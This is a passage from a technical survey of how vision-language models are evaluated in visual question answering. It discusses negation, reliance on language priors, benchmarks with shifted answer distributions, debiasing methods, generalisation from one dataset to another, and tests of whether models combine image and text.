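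This evidence suggests that LXMERT learned more than the templates but less than negation in general, since its rule transfers to new objects but only partly to new sentence structures. The CARETS experiment can't distinguish learning negation from learning the templates, because it never withheld a template. Retraining on half of the negation templates and testing on the other half, or on negations that people wrote themselves, would show how far the skill extends. The jump to 90.5% shows that the gap is easy to close on a known test, but without those further tests it is little evidence of how the retrained model would handle a user's own phrasing.

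### Negation in current models

Larger models trained on web data still had trouble with negation, at least those that researchers tested in early 2025. Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench mainly for models that embed images and text jointly and score how well they match. To make the test captions, a language model proposes objects that are absent from a picture, an object detector checks that they are absent if the dataset has no object labels, and the pipeline writes captions that mention both present and absent things. In one task, the tested model retrieves pictures that contain one thing and lack another. In the other, it chooses among descriptions that differ only in what they affirm or deny. The researchers concluded that the models do not understand negation.

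*NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negated multiple-choice questions about images and found significant limitations in how they handle negation. As model size increased, performance first got worse and then improved.

Among the six older models tested in CARETS, LXMERT was the best on plain questions and the worst on negated ones, and CNN+LSTM was the reverse. A possible explanation is that when a model overlooks "not", the better it answers the plain question, the more reliably it gets the negated one wrong. Its scores on negated questions recover only once it also takes the negation into account. If this explanation is right, the larger models in the study were beginning to take it into account.

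Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover models released since then. Neither measures whether a model's answers stay consistent when a question is paraphrased. Alhamoud and colleagues use a language model to paraphrase their captions, but they do this to vary the wording of the test. Measuring consistency would require asking a current model several versions of the same question and comparing its answers, as Shah and colleagues did with the consensus score.

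## Reliance on language priors and shifted answer distributions

LXMERT's habit of answering "no" to long logical questions is one example of reliance on a language prior, where a question's wording alone suggests the answer. Researchers measure how far such priors go with a question-only baseline, which never receives the image. (Research on text inference has a counterpart, the hypothesis-only baseline.)

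Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, fine-tuned BERT on only the questions of VQA v2, and it scored 39.47%. VisualBERT, which also received the images, scored 70.37%. A network that saw only the images scored much lower, at 24.8% on the validation questions, practically the same as always giving the most common answer (24.7%). Tan and Bansal's text-only baseline reached 44.3%, so BERT's score isn't the most a model can score without the images.

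An ordinary test gives the same credit to a model that recognises a yellow banana and one that guesses "yellow", so these numbers don't show that VisualBERT answers half of its questions without using the image.

### A toy example

Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training questions are yellow and 10% are green. The ordinary test has the same proportions, but in the shifted test every banana is green. For both colours, 60% of the photographs are clear enough to show the banana's colour. Three models answer "What colour is the banana?" as follows.

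| Model | Ordinary test | All-green test |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always answers "yellow" | 90% | 0% |
| Looks, answers "yellow" if the photo is unclear | 96% | 60% |
| Looks, tosses a coin if the photo is unclear | 80% | 80% |

The 96% is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9. The coin-tosser scores lowest on the ordinary test, below a model that never uses the image, but highest on the shifted test. The model in the middle row uses the image whenever it helps and still loses 36 points on the shifted test, so a large drop doesn't show that a model ignores images.

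### Three benchmarks that shift the answers

To build VQA-CP ("changing priors"), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by question type (the first few words) and correct answer. Questions that begin "What color is the" form one group if the answer is "white" and another if it is "black". Each group goes entirely to the training set or entirely to the test set. The procedure assigns the groups so that the training set still covers nearly all the words in the test questions (99% in VQA-CP v2) and most of the answers. Because the photographs in both sets come from the same source, the benchmark isolates the change in which answers go with which opening words. A rule that gives the most common training answer for each question type scores 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. Agrawal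 and colleagues' question-only network falls from 43.0% to 16.0%.

GQA-OOD leaves the training data alone and looks for rare answers in the existing test questions. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, start from GQA's own groups, which depend on both the type of question and the thing it is about, such as the colour of roses. They keep only groups with lopsided answers. Their measure is entropy divided by its maximum, where pᵢ is the share of answer i and d is the number of different answers:

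ē = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d

An entropy measure of 1 means that all answers in a group of questions are equally common, and only groups that score below 0.9 stay in. An answer belongs to the tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group, and more common answers belong to the head. For example, if 20 questions about roses have 14 answers of "red", three of "white", two of "pink" and one of "blue", the entropy measure is 0.66, so the group stays in. The average count is 5 and the cut-off is 6, so "red" is in the head and the other three colours are in the tail. The gap between head and tail accuracy shows how much worse a model does when the right answer is unusual for its context, and measuring it requires no retraining.

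Both benchmarks define which answers are usual based on the question. Dancette and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, also considered shortcuts that need the image. They searched the VQA v2 training set for simple rules that predict an answer from words and visual elements that occur together. For example, a rule might predict "tennis" when the question contains the word "sport" and the image contains a racket. Their benchmark, VQA-CE, consists of counterexamples, questions for which these rules give the wrong answer, such as one about a game of squash. A model that uses the image can still fail on these questions if it relies only on the racket.

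### How the transformers score

Li, Gan and Liu report 72.70% for the base version of UNITER on VQA v2 and 46.93% on VQA-CP v2. The larger version scores 73.82% and 50.98%. They didn't test LXMERT, whose pre-training had covered the questions.

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested LXMERT in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* and got 64.51% on VQA v2 and 40.96% on VQA-CP v2. The VQA v2 score is close to what Jolly and Kapoor measured without LXMERT's own pre-training and about 9 points below what they measured with it, so Peng and colleagues probably didn't start from the published weights. That would avoid the contamination, but the result would then reflect LXMERT's architecture more than the pre-trained model.

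The differences are much smaller on GQA-OOD. Li, Gan and Liu report head and tail accuracy for UNITER and BAN, but only overall accuracy for LXMERT.

| Model | All | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 50.2% | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| UNITER, base | 53.4% | 56.5% | 48.5% |
| UNITER, large | 53.7% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| LXMERT | 53.9% | – | – |

UNITER's base version beats BAN by 4.6 points on questions with common answers and by just over one point on those with rare answers. There are only 1,063 rare-answer questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. Pre-training on image-text pairs seems to have helped mostly on questions with common answers.

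### From a lower score to reliance on the prior

The usual argument from VQA-CP runs like this:

1. In the training data, the answer largely follows from the type of question.
2. The test data reverse that pattern.
3. Accuracy on the test data is much lower.
4. So the model was answering from the pattern and not from the image.

VQA-CP's training set is constructed so that answers follow question types, but a question's opening words are not the only source of bias. Peng and colleagues took models trained on whole questions and gave them the image with either the opening words or the rest of the question. On VQA-CP v2, LXMERT scored 21.1% from the opening words and 36.8% from the rest. They conclude that the objects and other concepts in a question contribute more to the bias than its type does. This is probably too strong, because some of the 36.8% is legitimate question answering. Without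 its opening words, "Is the person wearing shorts?" becomes "wearing shorts?", which anyone with the picture can still answer properly.

VQA-CP does reverse the answer prior between training and test, but it changes both sets relative to VQA v2. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, which weakens the prior, and VQA-CP breaks up these pairs. UNITER's fall from 72.70% on VQA v2 to 46.93% on VQA-CP therefore compares two trained copies of the model, one of which had a stronger bias to learn from. A fair comparison uses a single trained copy. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) does this with the recurrent model BUTD, which scored 64.7% on 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set and 38.8% on the official test set. Accuracy still falls under this stricter comparison, at least for this model.

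The conclusion needs more support, because accuracy could also fall for lack of relevant training examples. A model that has never seen "skiing" as the answer to a "What sport" question may fail to give that answer. Yes/no questions help separate the two explanations, because random guessing gets about half of them right. BUTD's accuracy on them falls from 79.5% to 43.0%, and Agrawal and colleagues' question-only network gets 35.1%. Scores below chance are hard to explain by missing examples, but would be expected if a model favours the answer that was common in training. On open questions, BUTD falls only from 55.7% to 44.0%, which fits either explanation. As the banana example shows, even a model proven to rely on the prior can still regularly use the image.

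A more basic objection is that there is nothing wrong with learning that roses are usually red. Kervadec and colleagues complain that artificial shifts don't reflect real-world tendencies and so produce unsuitable models. Probability theory says how a sound learner should combine the prior with the picture:

odds of green after looking = odds before looking × (chance of this picture if green / chance of this picture if yellow)

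In the toy training data, the odds of "green" against "yellow" are 1 to 9 before the image is considered. If an image of a plainly green banana is 1,000 times more likely when the answer is "green" than when it is "yellow", the odds become about 111 to 1 in favour of "green". A model that weighs the prior correctly therefore relies on it for unclear images and loses almost no accuracy on clear ones. A model that calls a plainly green banana yellow is giving the prior too much weight, even though "yellow" is usually right.

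The objection does count against VQA-CP in particular. Each combination of question type and answer appears in either the training set or the test set, but not both, so "green" may never occur in training as the correct answer to a "What color is the" question. A model that relied on its training data would then give "green" a prior probability close to zero and need overwhelming evidence from the image to choose it. It could still learn the word from other types of question, and a person would make that connection at once, but this tests transfer between question types as much as use of the image. GQA-OOD is a fairer test because its training data contain the natural mix of common and rare cases. UNITER's base version scores 8 points lower on GQA-OOD's rare cases (the tail) than on its common ones (the head), while it scores 26 points lower on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2. I think the 8-point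 drop is the better guide to how much ordinary priors hurt the model, although unusual objects may also be harder to recognise.

### How debiasing methods work

The most common remedy trains the main model in an ensemble with the question-only model. Suppose the question-only model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, while the main model, which also receives the image, gives each 0.5. The simplest kind of ensemble multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. It is 0.11 for a yellow banana and 2.30 for a green one, so the main model changes little in the first case and a lot in the second, where it can improve only by using the image. Without the question-only model, the loss would be 0.69 in both cases. At test time, the main model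 is used without the question-only model.

RUBi and LMH are variants of this idea. RUBi trains a question-only branch alongside the main model, uses it to adjust the loss, and drops it after training. LMH trains the biased model first. The main model then learns how much weight to give the biased prediction for each question, with a penalty that discourages weights near zero.

Other methods change the training data. CSS creates counterfactual samples by masking the decisive word in a question or the crucial object in an image. For example, when the banana is masked, the image no longer supports the answer "green", and the model learns not to give it. MUTANT adds many image-question pairs, generated by rules to counter the bias of the training split. It reached 69.52% on VQA-CP v2, almost 23 points above UNITER's base version. Li, Gan and Liu consider MUTANT very task-specific, since each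 new benchmark would need new rules. The added pairs may also supply some of the combinations withheld from the training split, so part of the score may come from a smaller shift between training and test data rather than from better handling of the original shift.

Other methods train models to attend to the image regions that people consider relevant. Kervadec and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which training on random regions worked at least as well, so the benefit can't have come from attending to the relevant ones.

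### Gains that depend on knowing the split

Teney and colleagues found three faults in how researchers used VQA-CP. Most methods rely on knowing that the test answers roughly invert the training answers. Many researchers choose their settings on the test set, because the benchmark has no official validation set. They also check ordinary performance only after retraining on VQA v2, which hides any loss in that performance because its answers are more balanced.

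To show how much these practices help, Teney and colleagues built baselines with no practical use. One picks answers at random, without using the image or a neural network, and favours those that were rare in training for the question's type. Another pairs each question with a random image and trains BUTD to give the correct answer a low score for that pair. The last column shows accuracy on the 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set.

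| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| RUBi | 47.1% | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | – |
| LMH | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | – |
| Inverted guessing | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| BUTD with random images | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

Inverted guessing beats RUBi and LMH on yes/no and number questions. Training with random images beats both overall, but costs 10 points on the held-out questions, so most of the gain is a trade and not an improvement. RUBi's entire advantage over plain BUTD comes from yes/no and number questions, and LMH gains only 3 points on the open questions in the "other" column. (The RUBi and LMH figures come from their own publications, so small differences may reflect the implementation.)

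Teney and colleagues still see some value in the methods. With a weaker setting, random images raised accuracy on open questions from 44.0% to 46.0% but lowered it on the held-out ones from 55.7% to 53.4%, which they read as a sign of some real generalisation. They recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on open questions, which are much harder to game.

The same doubt applies to a remedy that Peng and colleagues tried on LXMERT. They trained it on reordered questions, such as "the flower what color is?", and gained 10 points on VQA-CP v2 without any dedicated debiasing method. They attribute the gain to reordering, which they say disrupts the link between a question's type and its answer, the link on which VQA-CP is built. Their question-only model also improved, from 21.4% to 27.8%, when they moved the opening words to the end, and its accuracy on number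 questions rose from 12.1% to 39.3%. A model without images can't have learned to use them, so such a gain on VQA-CP is not in itself evidence of better use of the image.

According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the three bias-reduction methods that Kervadec and colleagues tried on GQA-OOD raised tail accuracy. Dancette and colleagues found existing methods largely ineffective on VQA-CE. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues share the concern about known shifts and test models on entirely different datasets instead.

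### Current models and pictures that contradict what they know

Large vision-language models have learned far more facts than any VQA training set contains, and these can act as priors too. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe or a chicken with a third leg, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models scored 100% on a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar fact instead of the picture. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

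The errors cluster on the familiar answer, which difficulty alone wouldn't cause. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and more than halved the share of familiar answers, to 35.12%. Some of these tasks are also hard, such as counting the rows of an altered Go board, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on easier counting. It used 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers were small. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are based on majority votes of 25 people and so overstate individual accuracy.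 On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number in 39.1% of cases and another wrong number in 11.4%. They were more easily misled by a missing part than by an extra one.

This failure differs somewhat from the one VQA-CP was designed to expose. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed, so the word "parrot" was not prompting the usual answer. The models apparently recognise the parrot in the picture and then give the number of legs that parrots have. The closest precedent is VQA-CE, where seeing a racket is enough for a model to answer "tennis". A question-only baseline would miss much of this problem because the shortcut starts from the image.

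Warning the models that some pictures had been edited raised accuracy on those pictures only from 49.5% to 53.8%. The main results are for models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open-weight models added 3.8 points on average, but Alzahrani and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, and these two may do better that way.

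## Generalisation from one question-answering dataset to another

VQA-CP reverses one known pattern, so a fall in accuracy is fairly easy to interpret, but researchers can also design remedies around the reversal. When they train a model on one dataset and test it on another, the photographs, phrasing, common answers and required skills may all change at once, in ways nobody chose. A fall in accuracy is then harder to explain, but the test is closer to real use.

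*Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal et al., 2022) reports 128 experiments on two models, ViLBERT and ALBEF. ALBEF is newer, receives image patches instead of region features, and has an additional pre-training task that trains it to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The researchers built a classifier version of each model, which picks from a list of frequent answers, and a generative version, which writes its answer. They trained each version with and without pre-training on image-text pairs.

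The models were fine-tuned on one of four datasets and tested on all four, without any adaptation. The datasets were VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome and VizWiz. Visual Genome has 1.7 million questions about whole photographs or parts of them, none of which are yes/no questions. Only VizWiz comes from real use. Visually impaired people took the photographs and asked the questions aloud. About 21% of its questions involve reading text in the picture, and 28% are unanswerable because the photograph is blurred, is badly lit or misses the object.

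The table gives the accuracy of generative ALBEF after pre-training on 14 million images.

| Fine-tuned on | VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

Comparisons are fairest within a column, because some test sets are harder than others. The model trained on VQA v2 scores 33 points lower on Visual Genome than on VQA v2, but a model trained on Visual Genome reaches only 44.6% there. The VQA v2 model is therefore 5.3 points behind, the smallest drop in the study. On VizWiz, even the best model trained on another dataset scores 27.3 points below the one trained on VizWiz. The equivalent gaps are 21.8 points on VQA v2 and 14.1 on GQA. The largest drop in the table is 41.4 points, for the model trained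 on VizWiz and tested on GQA.

VQA v2 is the best of the four datasets to train on if the model will be tested on a different one. Agrawal and colleagues suspect this is because VQA v2 is more varied. Size can't be the reason, since Visual Genome has about twice as many training questions. VizWiz has only 20,523 training questions, and ViLBERT models trained on it answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 35% of VQA v2 questions and 65% of Visual Genome questions, although almost all of these have answers.

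### Answers missing from the training data

To measure how much a fixed answer list limits scores, Agrawal and colleagues calculated the score of a perfect classifier, one that correctly answers every question whose answer is on its list. With VQA v2's list, it would reach 96.7% on GQA, 65.1% on Visual Genome and only 43.6% on VizWiz. The real classifiers score at least 21.5 points below the perfect classifier on every pairing of datasets. On GQA, a perfect classifier with the VQA v2 list would lose about 3 points, much less than the models actually lose.

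Generative models don't choose from a list of answers, but they may still be unlikely to produce answers that were rare in training. The researchers therefore also compared models only on questions whose answers are frequent in both training sets. For generative ALBEF, this restriction changes the gap between the model trained on the other dataset and the one trained on the test dataset as follows:

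| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Gap, all questions | Gap, shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | GQA | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| VQA v2 | Visual Genome | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| VQA v2 | VizWiz | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| GQA | VQA v2 | 21.8 | 15.1 |
| Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 38.7 | 9.6 |
| Visual Genome | GQA | 40.6 | 18.4 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the difficulty remains even on questions with shared answers. This is clearly true of the model trained on VQA v2, whose gaps hardly change. But for the model trained on Visual Genome, three quarters of the gap on VQA v2 disappears. Its fine-tuning data contained no yes/no questions, which mostly explains its low overall score.

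An answer can also appear in both training sets but be much rarer in one. For generative ALBEF, the answers that lost the most accuracy tended to be rarer in the other dataset, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.55 depending on the pairing. Rarity explains part of the loss, but very little of it on VizWiz.

The researchers also favour generation over classification, but the evidence is mixed. On questions with shared answers, the generative version of ALBEF is more accurate than the classifier version in 11 of the 12 pairings of different datasets. For ViLBERT, the classifier is more accurate in 11 of the 12. This may be because ALBEF's answer decoder starts from pre-trained weights, while the researchers pre-trained only ViLBERT's encoder, which they found made training more stable.

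### Correct answers that score zero

The standard metrics compare strings, so "helmet" scores zero when the expected answer is "helmets", and "table" scores zero when it is "on table". A model can learn such conventions from its training questions if they come from the same dataset as the test questions. Strict scoring could therefore give it a higher score than a model trained on another dataset, even if both understood the pictures equally well.

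Agrawal and colleagues had five people judge each of ViLBERT's answers to 10,000 questions each from VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome, and to 1,440 answerable questions from VizWiz. They counted an answer as correct if at least four of the five accepted it. Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher than under automatic scoring. It rose more for the generative version of the model than for the classifier. The classifier had done better under automatic scoring, but the generative version did better on every test set under human scoring. On most datasets, accuracy also rose more for models trained on a different dataset than for those trained on the same one. Human scoring therefore narrows the gap between the two, but models still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on.

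The human scores also have problems. On 32% of the questions, the judges split three to two, and the four-out-of-five rule counts all these answers as wrong, even those that three judges accepted. Some answers also scored lower with the judges than with the metric. For example, "yes" earned full marks for "Is the kite flying high enough?", but four of the five judges rejected it. Since the judges saw only ViLBERT's answers, nobody knows how much of ALBEF's gaps in the tables above comes from scoring.

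### Too little pre-training

Pre-training on more varied pictures and captions helps in almost all pairings of fine-tuning and test datasets. For both models, the largest gain is on a dataset other than the one used for fine-tuning. However, gains on other datasets are not consistently larger than on the model's own dataset, although varied pre-training might be expected to help most on unfamiliar ones. Pre-training helps least on VizWiz and hurts some models fine-tuned on it.

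The typical gain from image-text pre-training is small. With 4 million pre-training images, the median improvement was 1.9 points for ALBEF's classifier version and 4.9 for the generative one. Expanding to 14 million images added a median of 0.1 and 0.6 points, respectively. All these models, including those without image-text pre-training, started with BERT's weights, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of language pre-training.

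ALBEF's pre-training data also included captioned images from COCO and Visual Genome, the sources of the pictures in every dataset except VizWiz. Only VizWiz's photographs come from a clearly different source, which may be why pre-training helps so little there. Agrawal and colleagues note that pre-training on billions of pairs might have a different effect, but leave that to later work.

### The benchmark or the task

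None of these explanations accounts for the whole gap, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the models learn to solve specific benchmarks rather than the task of answering questions about images. In samples of failures, they found that some models seemed to depend on the form of the question. Most VQA v2 training questions with the answer "chair" ask what someone is sitting on, while GQA asks "What kind of furniture is…?" ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 gets 48% of the "chair" questions right on VQA v2 and 38% on GQA. Another ViLBERT, trained on Visual Genome, answered "woman" when asked whether the person cutting carrots was right-handed or left-handed.

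These examples support the claim that models learn patterns specific to their benchmark, but the claim that they don't learn the task goes too far. ALBEF trained on VQA v2 does almost as well on Visual Genome as ALBEF trained on Visual Genome, which would be impossible if it had learned only how to handle VQA v2. The datasets also require different skills. GQA has more questions that combine several conditions, such as "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?", and VizWiz often requires reading. A model with little practice in reading text will do badly on VizWiz even if everything it learned from VQA v2 is sound. The experiments don't show how much of the poor transfer comes from missing skills and how much from benchmark-specific patterns.

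The study didn't include LXMERT or VisualBERT. ViLBERT is closely related to both, and the results of Bugliarello and colleagues under equal training conditions make it likely that all three would show similar drops in accuracy. ALBEF works without a detector and still loses accuracy, so region features can't be the only cause. But the size of the drop in another model can't be estimated from ViLBERT and ALBEF alone, particularly when its pre-training data differ. VizWiz would be a cleaner test of generalisation for the published LXMERT, because that model's pre-training covered both VQA v2 and GQA.

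### The same experiment with a newer model

*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan et al., 2025) ran a similar test with PaliGemma-3B, a small generative model that Google released in 2024. The model was fine-tuned on VQA v2 and tested on nine other datasets. Three of these take both their images and their questions from different sources than VQA v2: VizWiz, TextVQA (which requires reading text in the images) and OK-VQA (which requires outside knowledge).

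| | VQA v2 | VizWiz | TextVQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.4% | 16.8% | 14.9% | 28.6% |
| After fine-tuning on VQA v2 | 86.3% | 22.9% | 42.1% | 48.3% |

PaliGemma scores 14 points higher than ALBEF on VQA v2 but only 3 points higher on VizWiz, although the two studies used somewhat different sets of VizWiz questions. Fine-tuning on VQA v2 improved accuracy on all nine other datasets, so some of what the training taught does transfer. Part of the improvement may just come from learning to give short answers. LLaVA-7B, another model in the study, scored 3.3% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning, which is too low to reflect what it can recognise.

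With FTP, which limits how far each layer's weights can move from their pre-trained values, average accuracy on the three distant datasets rose from 37.8% to 42.0%, while accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 86.3% to 81.8%.

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure how far each dataset is from the training data. They represent every question-image pair as a vector z and calculate its Mahalanobis distance from the training set:

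distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average training vector and Σ describes how the training vectors vary. In one dimension, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Accuracy tends to fall as the average distance rises, with a correlation of −0.78 when the vectors represent image and question together. This is based on only ten datasets, and CV-VQA, a set of counting questions with one object erased from the image, is a conspicuous exception. Such a small edit barely changes the vector but can change the right answer. CV-VQA has the smallest distance of all the datasets, yet PaliGemma scores 17 points lower on it than on VQA v2.

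### When nobody knows the training distribution

Agrawal and colleagues could call a dataset out-of-distribution because they knew what they had fine-tuned their models on. The term is much harder to define for large current models. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *OODBench* that the usual definitions require either classes that are absent from the training data or familiar classes that look different from the training examples. A model trained on web-scale data has no fixed list of classes, and developers often don't disclose the data, so outsiders can't check either condition.

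Lin and colleagues propose counting an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such objects, they use two older models that score how well a label matches an image. A model flags an object if its label gets a low score or if another label scores higher. The hard part of their benchmark contains the cases that both models flag. Most of the tested models, which include GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, lose 20% to 30% in accuracy on this part when asked whether the object is present.

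This shows that incidental and oddly shaped objects are difficult, but not that they are outside the training distribution. Some of the photographs come from COCO, one of the most widely used image collections. For models with undisclosed training data, the researchers treat the loss of accuracy as evidence that the test data are out-of-distribution, so it is circular to say that the shift caused the loss.

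Another approach is to control one part of the training. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) studies the adapter that connects a vision model to a language model. The combined model fails to recognise zebras if the adapter's training data contained none, even if both models had already learned what a zebra is. Controlling the adapter's training data gives "out-of-distribution" a definite meaning, but only for the adapter.

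### Predicting which model will cope

Someone choosing a model for a new use may only need to predict which candidate will do best. In *Ranked from Within*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) ranked 47 models on nine VQA benchmarks without using the correct answers. They ran every model on the new questions and found that the probabilities each model assigned to its own output were a consistent basis for ranking.

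Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found a case where confidence is a poor guide. They pasted text into pictures denying that a visible object was there. The models that this misled stayed confident, and choosing by confidence could lead to a model more than 40 points worse than the best one. Their own method predicts a model's error from two measurements on familiar images and one estimate for the new ones:

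predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of misleading questions

Reliance is the extra error that a misleading cue causes, such as a kitchen scene that suggests a fork when there is none. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 40 percentage points, while model B has 10% and 5 points. If 10% of the new questions are misleading, A is the better choice, with a predicted error of 9% against 10.5%. If 80% are misleading, B is better, with 14% against 37%. In a test with preregistered predictions, choosing a model by predicted error instead of ordinary error lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on new images from two collections. On COCO it made no real difference, contrary to the preregistered prediction.

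The method covers only yes/no questions about whether an object is present. Someone also has to identify the misleading cue beforehand and label 650 to 1,200 examples to calibrate a detector for it. The method therefore suits shifts that are already understood, such as the one in VQA-CP. The shift from VQA v2 to VizWiz involves too many differences for a single cue to describe.

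## Whether the models use both the picture and the words

A low score on an unfamiliar dataset doesn't show how a model combined its inputs. A model's output can depend on both the picture and the words without depending on whether they match. For example, a model meant to score how well captions describe photographs might give points only for sharp photographs and short captions. Changing either input could change the score, but a photograph of a dog would score as high with "a cat" as with "a dog".

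Cross-modal use means that the output depends on how the image and text fit together. Two captions, C₀ and C₁, and the images they describe, I₀ and I₁, are enough to check for it. If s is the model's matching score, then

interaction = s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) − s(C₀, I₁) − s(C₁, I₀)

For the model above, the interaction is zero, because the points for each caption and photograph are added once and subtracted once. A positive value means the correct pairs have a higher total score than the swapped pairs.

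Accuracy is an unreliable sign that a model uses both the picture and the words. Models given no image answer many VQA questions correctly, while a model that counts three dogs when there are four was probably using the picture. Attention weights are also unreliable, because they show how much of each vector goes into an average but not what later layers do with the result. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) points out that they also don't show whether a word raised or lowered the score, which matters when the word makes a caption false.

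### Hiding one input while the model predicts the other

*Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) tested the five models that Bugliarello and colleagues had trained under equal conditions. It used 1,000 photographs with five captions each. People had linked each phrase in the captions to the objects it names in the photograph.

To test whether the image helps a model predict words, a program masks a phrase such as "girl", and the model must predict it. The model is given the whole image, the image without the girl, or no image. The program removes a region by replacing its features with an average feature vector. To remove the girl, it replaces every region that covers at least half of her. The loss is the sum of −log₂ p over the masked words, where p is the probability that the model gives the right word. A probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to the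 loss, and a probability of 1/8 adds 3.

To test whether text helps with objects, the program masks the girl's region instead. The model has to predict the probabilities that the object detector gave to its 1,601 classes, using the full caption, the caption without "girl", or no caption. The loss is the KL divergence, where g(c) is the detector's probability for class c and p(c) is the model's:

KL = Σ g(c) log(g(c) / p(c))

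It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Model predicts | Removed | Prediction gets worse by | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Whole image | up to 25% | VisualBERT | ViLBERT |
| Objects | Phrase naming the object | 0.5–3% | LXMERT | ViLBERT |
| Objects | Whole caption | 1–10% | LXMERT | ViLBERT |

The models restore missing words better than a copy of BERT trained on the same captions without images. They do worse than that copy when the image is withheld, so they have come to depend on it. Removing only the object that the missing word names has a relatively small effect, partly because overlapping image regions still contain some information about it.

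The percentages refer to two different losses, so they aren't strictly comparable. But removing the entire caption makes LXMERT only about 1% worse at predicting objects. Frank and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's five object layers can predict the missing region from the rest of the image.

The training labels may explain these models' apparent failure to use text to interpret images, because the labels came from a detector that never saw the captions. The researchers compared the detector's labels with the captions for 10,159 objects whose caption noun is also one of the detector's classes. The detector's top choice matched the noun in only 38% of cases, and the noun was among its top ten in 75%. A model that learned to copy "girl" from the caption would often be penalised because the detector had chosen "woman".

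Frank and colleagues therefore scored the models against the caption nouns instead, and looked separately at cases where the detector was right. The models still made almost no use of the caption, even though it contained the answer, so errors in the test labels can't explain the result. The researchers suspect that errors in the training labels do, but they didn't test this by training a model on clean labels. Changing the loss function, the starting weights or the masking of overlapping regions made no real difference.

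The asymmetry therefore doesn't prove that the architecture can't use text to interpret images. It also doesn't directly predict errors in question answering, which mostly requires using the image to choose words.

### Captions with one false detail

Foils, which are captions with one detail made false, test more directly whether a model uses both the picture and the words, because the picture and the rest of the caption stay the same. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of foils, such as "There are six zebras" for a picture whose true caption is "There are four zebras". A model passes an item if it gives the true caption a higher matching score than the foil, so a model that scored at random would pass 50% of the time. The table compares LXMERT and VisualBERT with GPT-2, a text-only model that chooses the more probable sentence.

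| What the foil changes | LXMERT | VisualBERT | GPT-2, no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 78.6% | 39.7% | 58.0% |
| One or several | 64.4% | 45.7% | 51.9% |
| Number, balanced | 62.2% | 48.2% | 51.6% |
| Number, all from 0 to 3 | 69.2% | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| Number, true count 4 or more, foil 0 to 3 | 42.6% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| Spatial relation | 60.2% | 39.7% | 75.0% |
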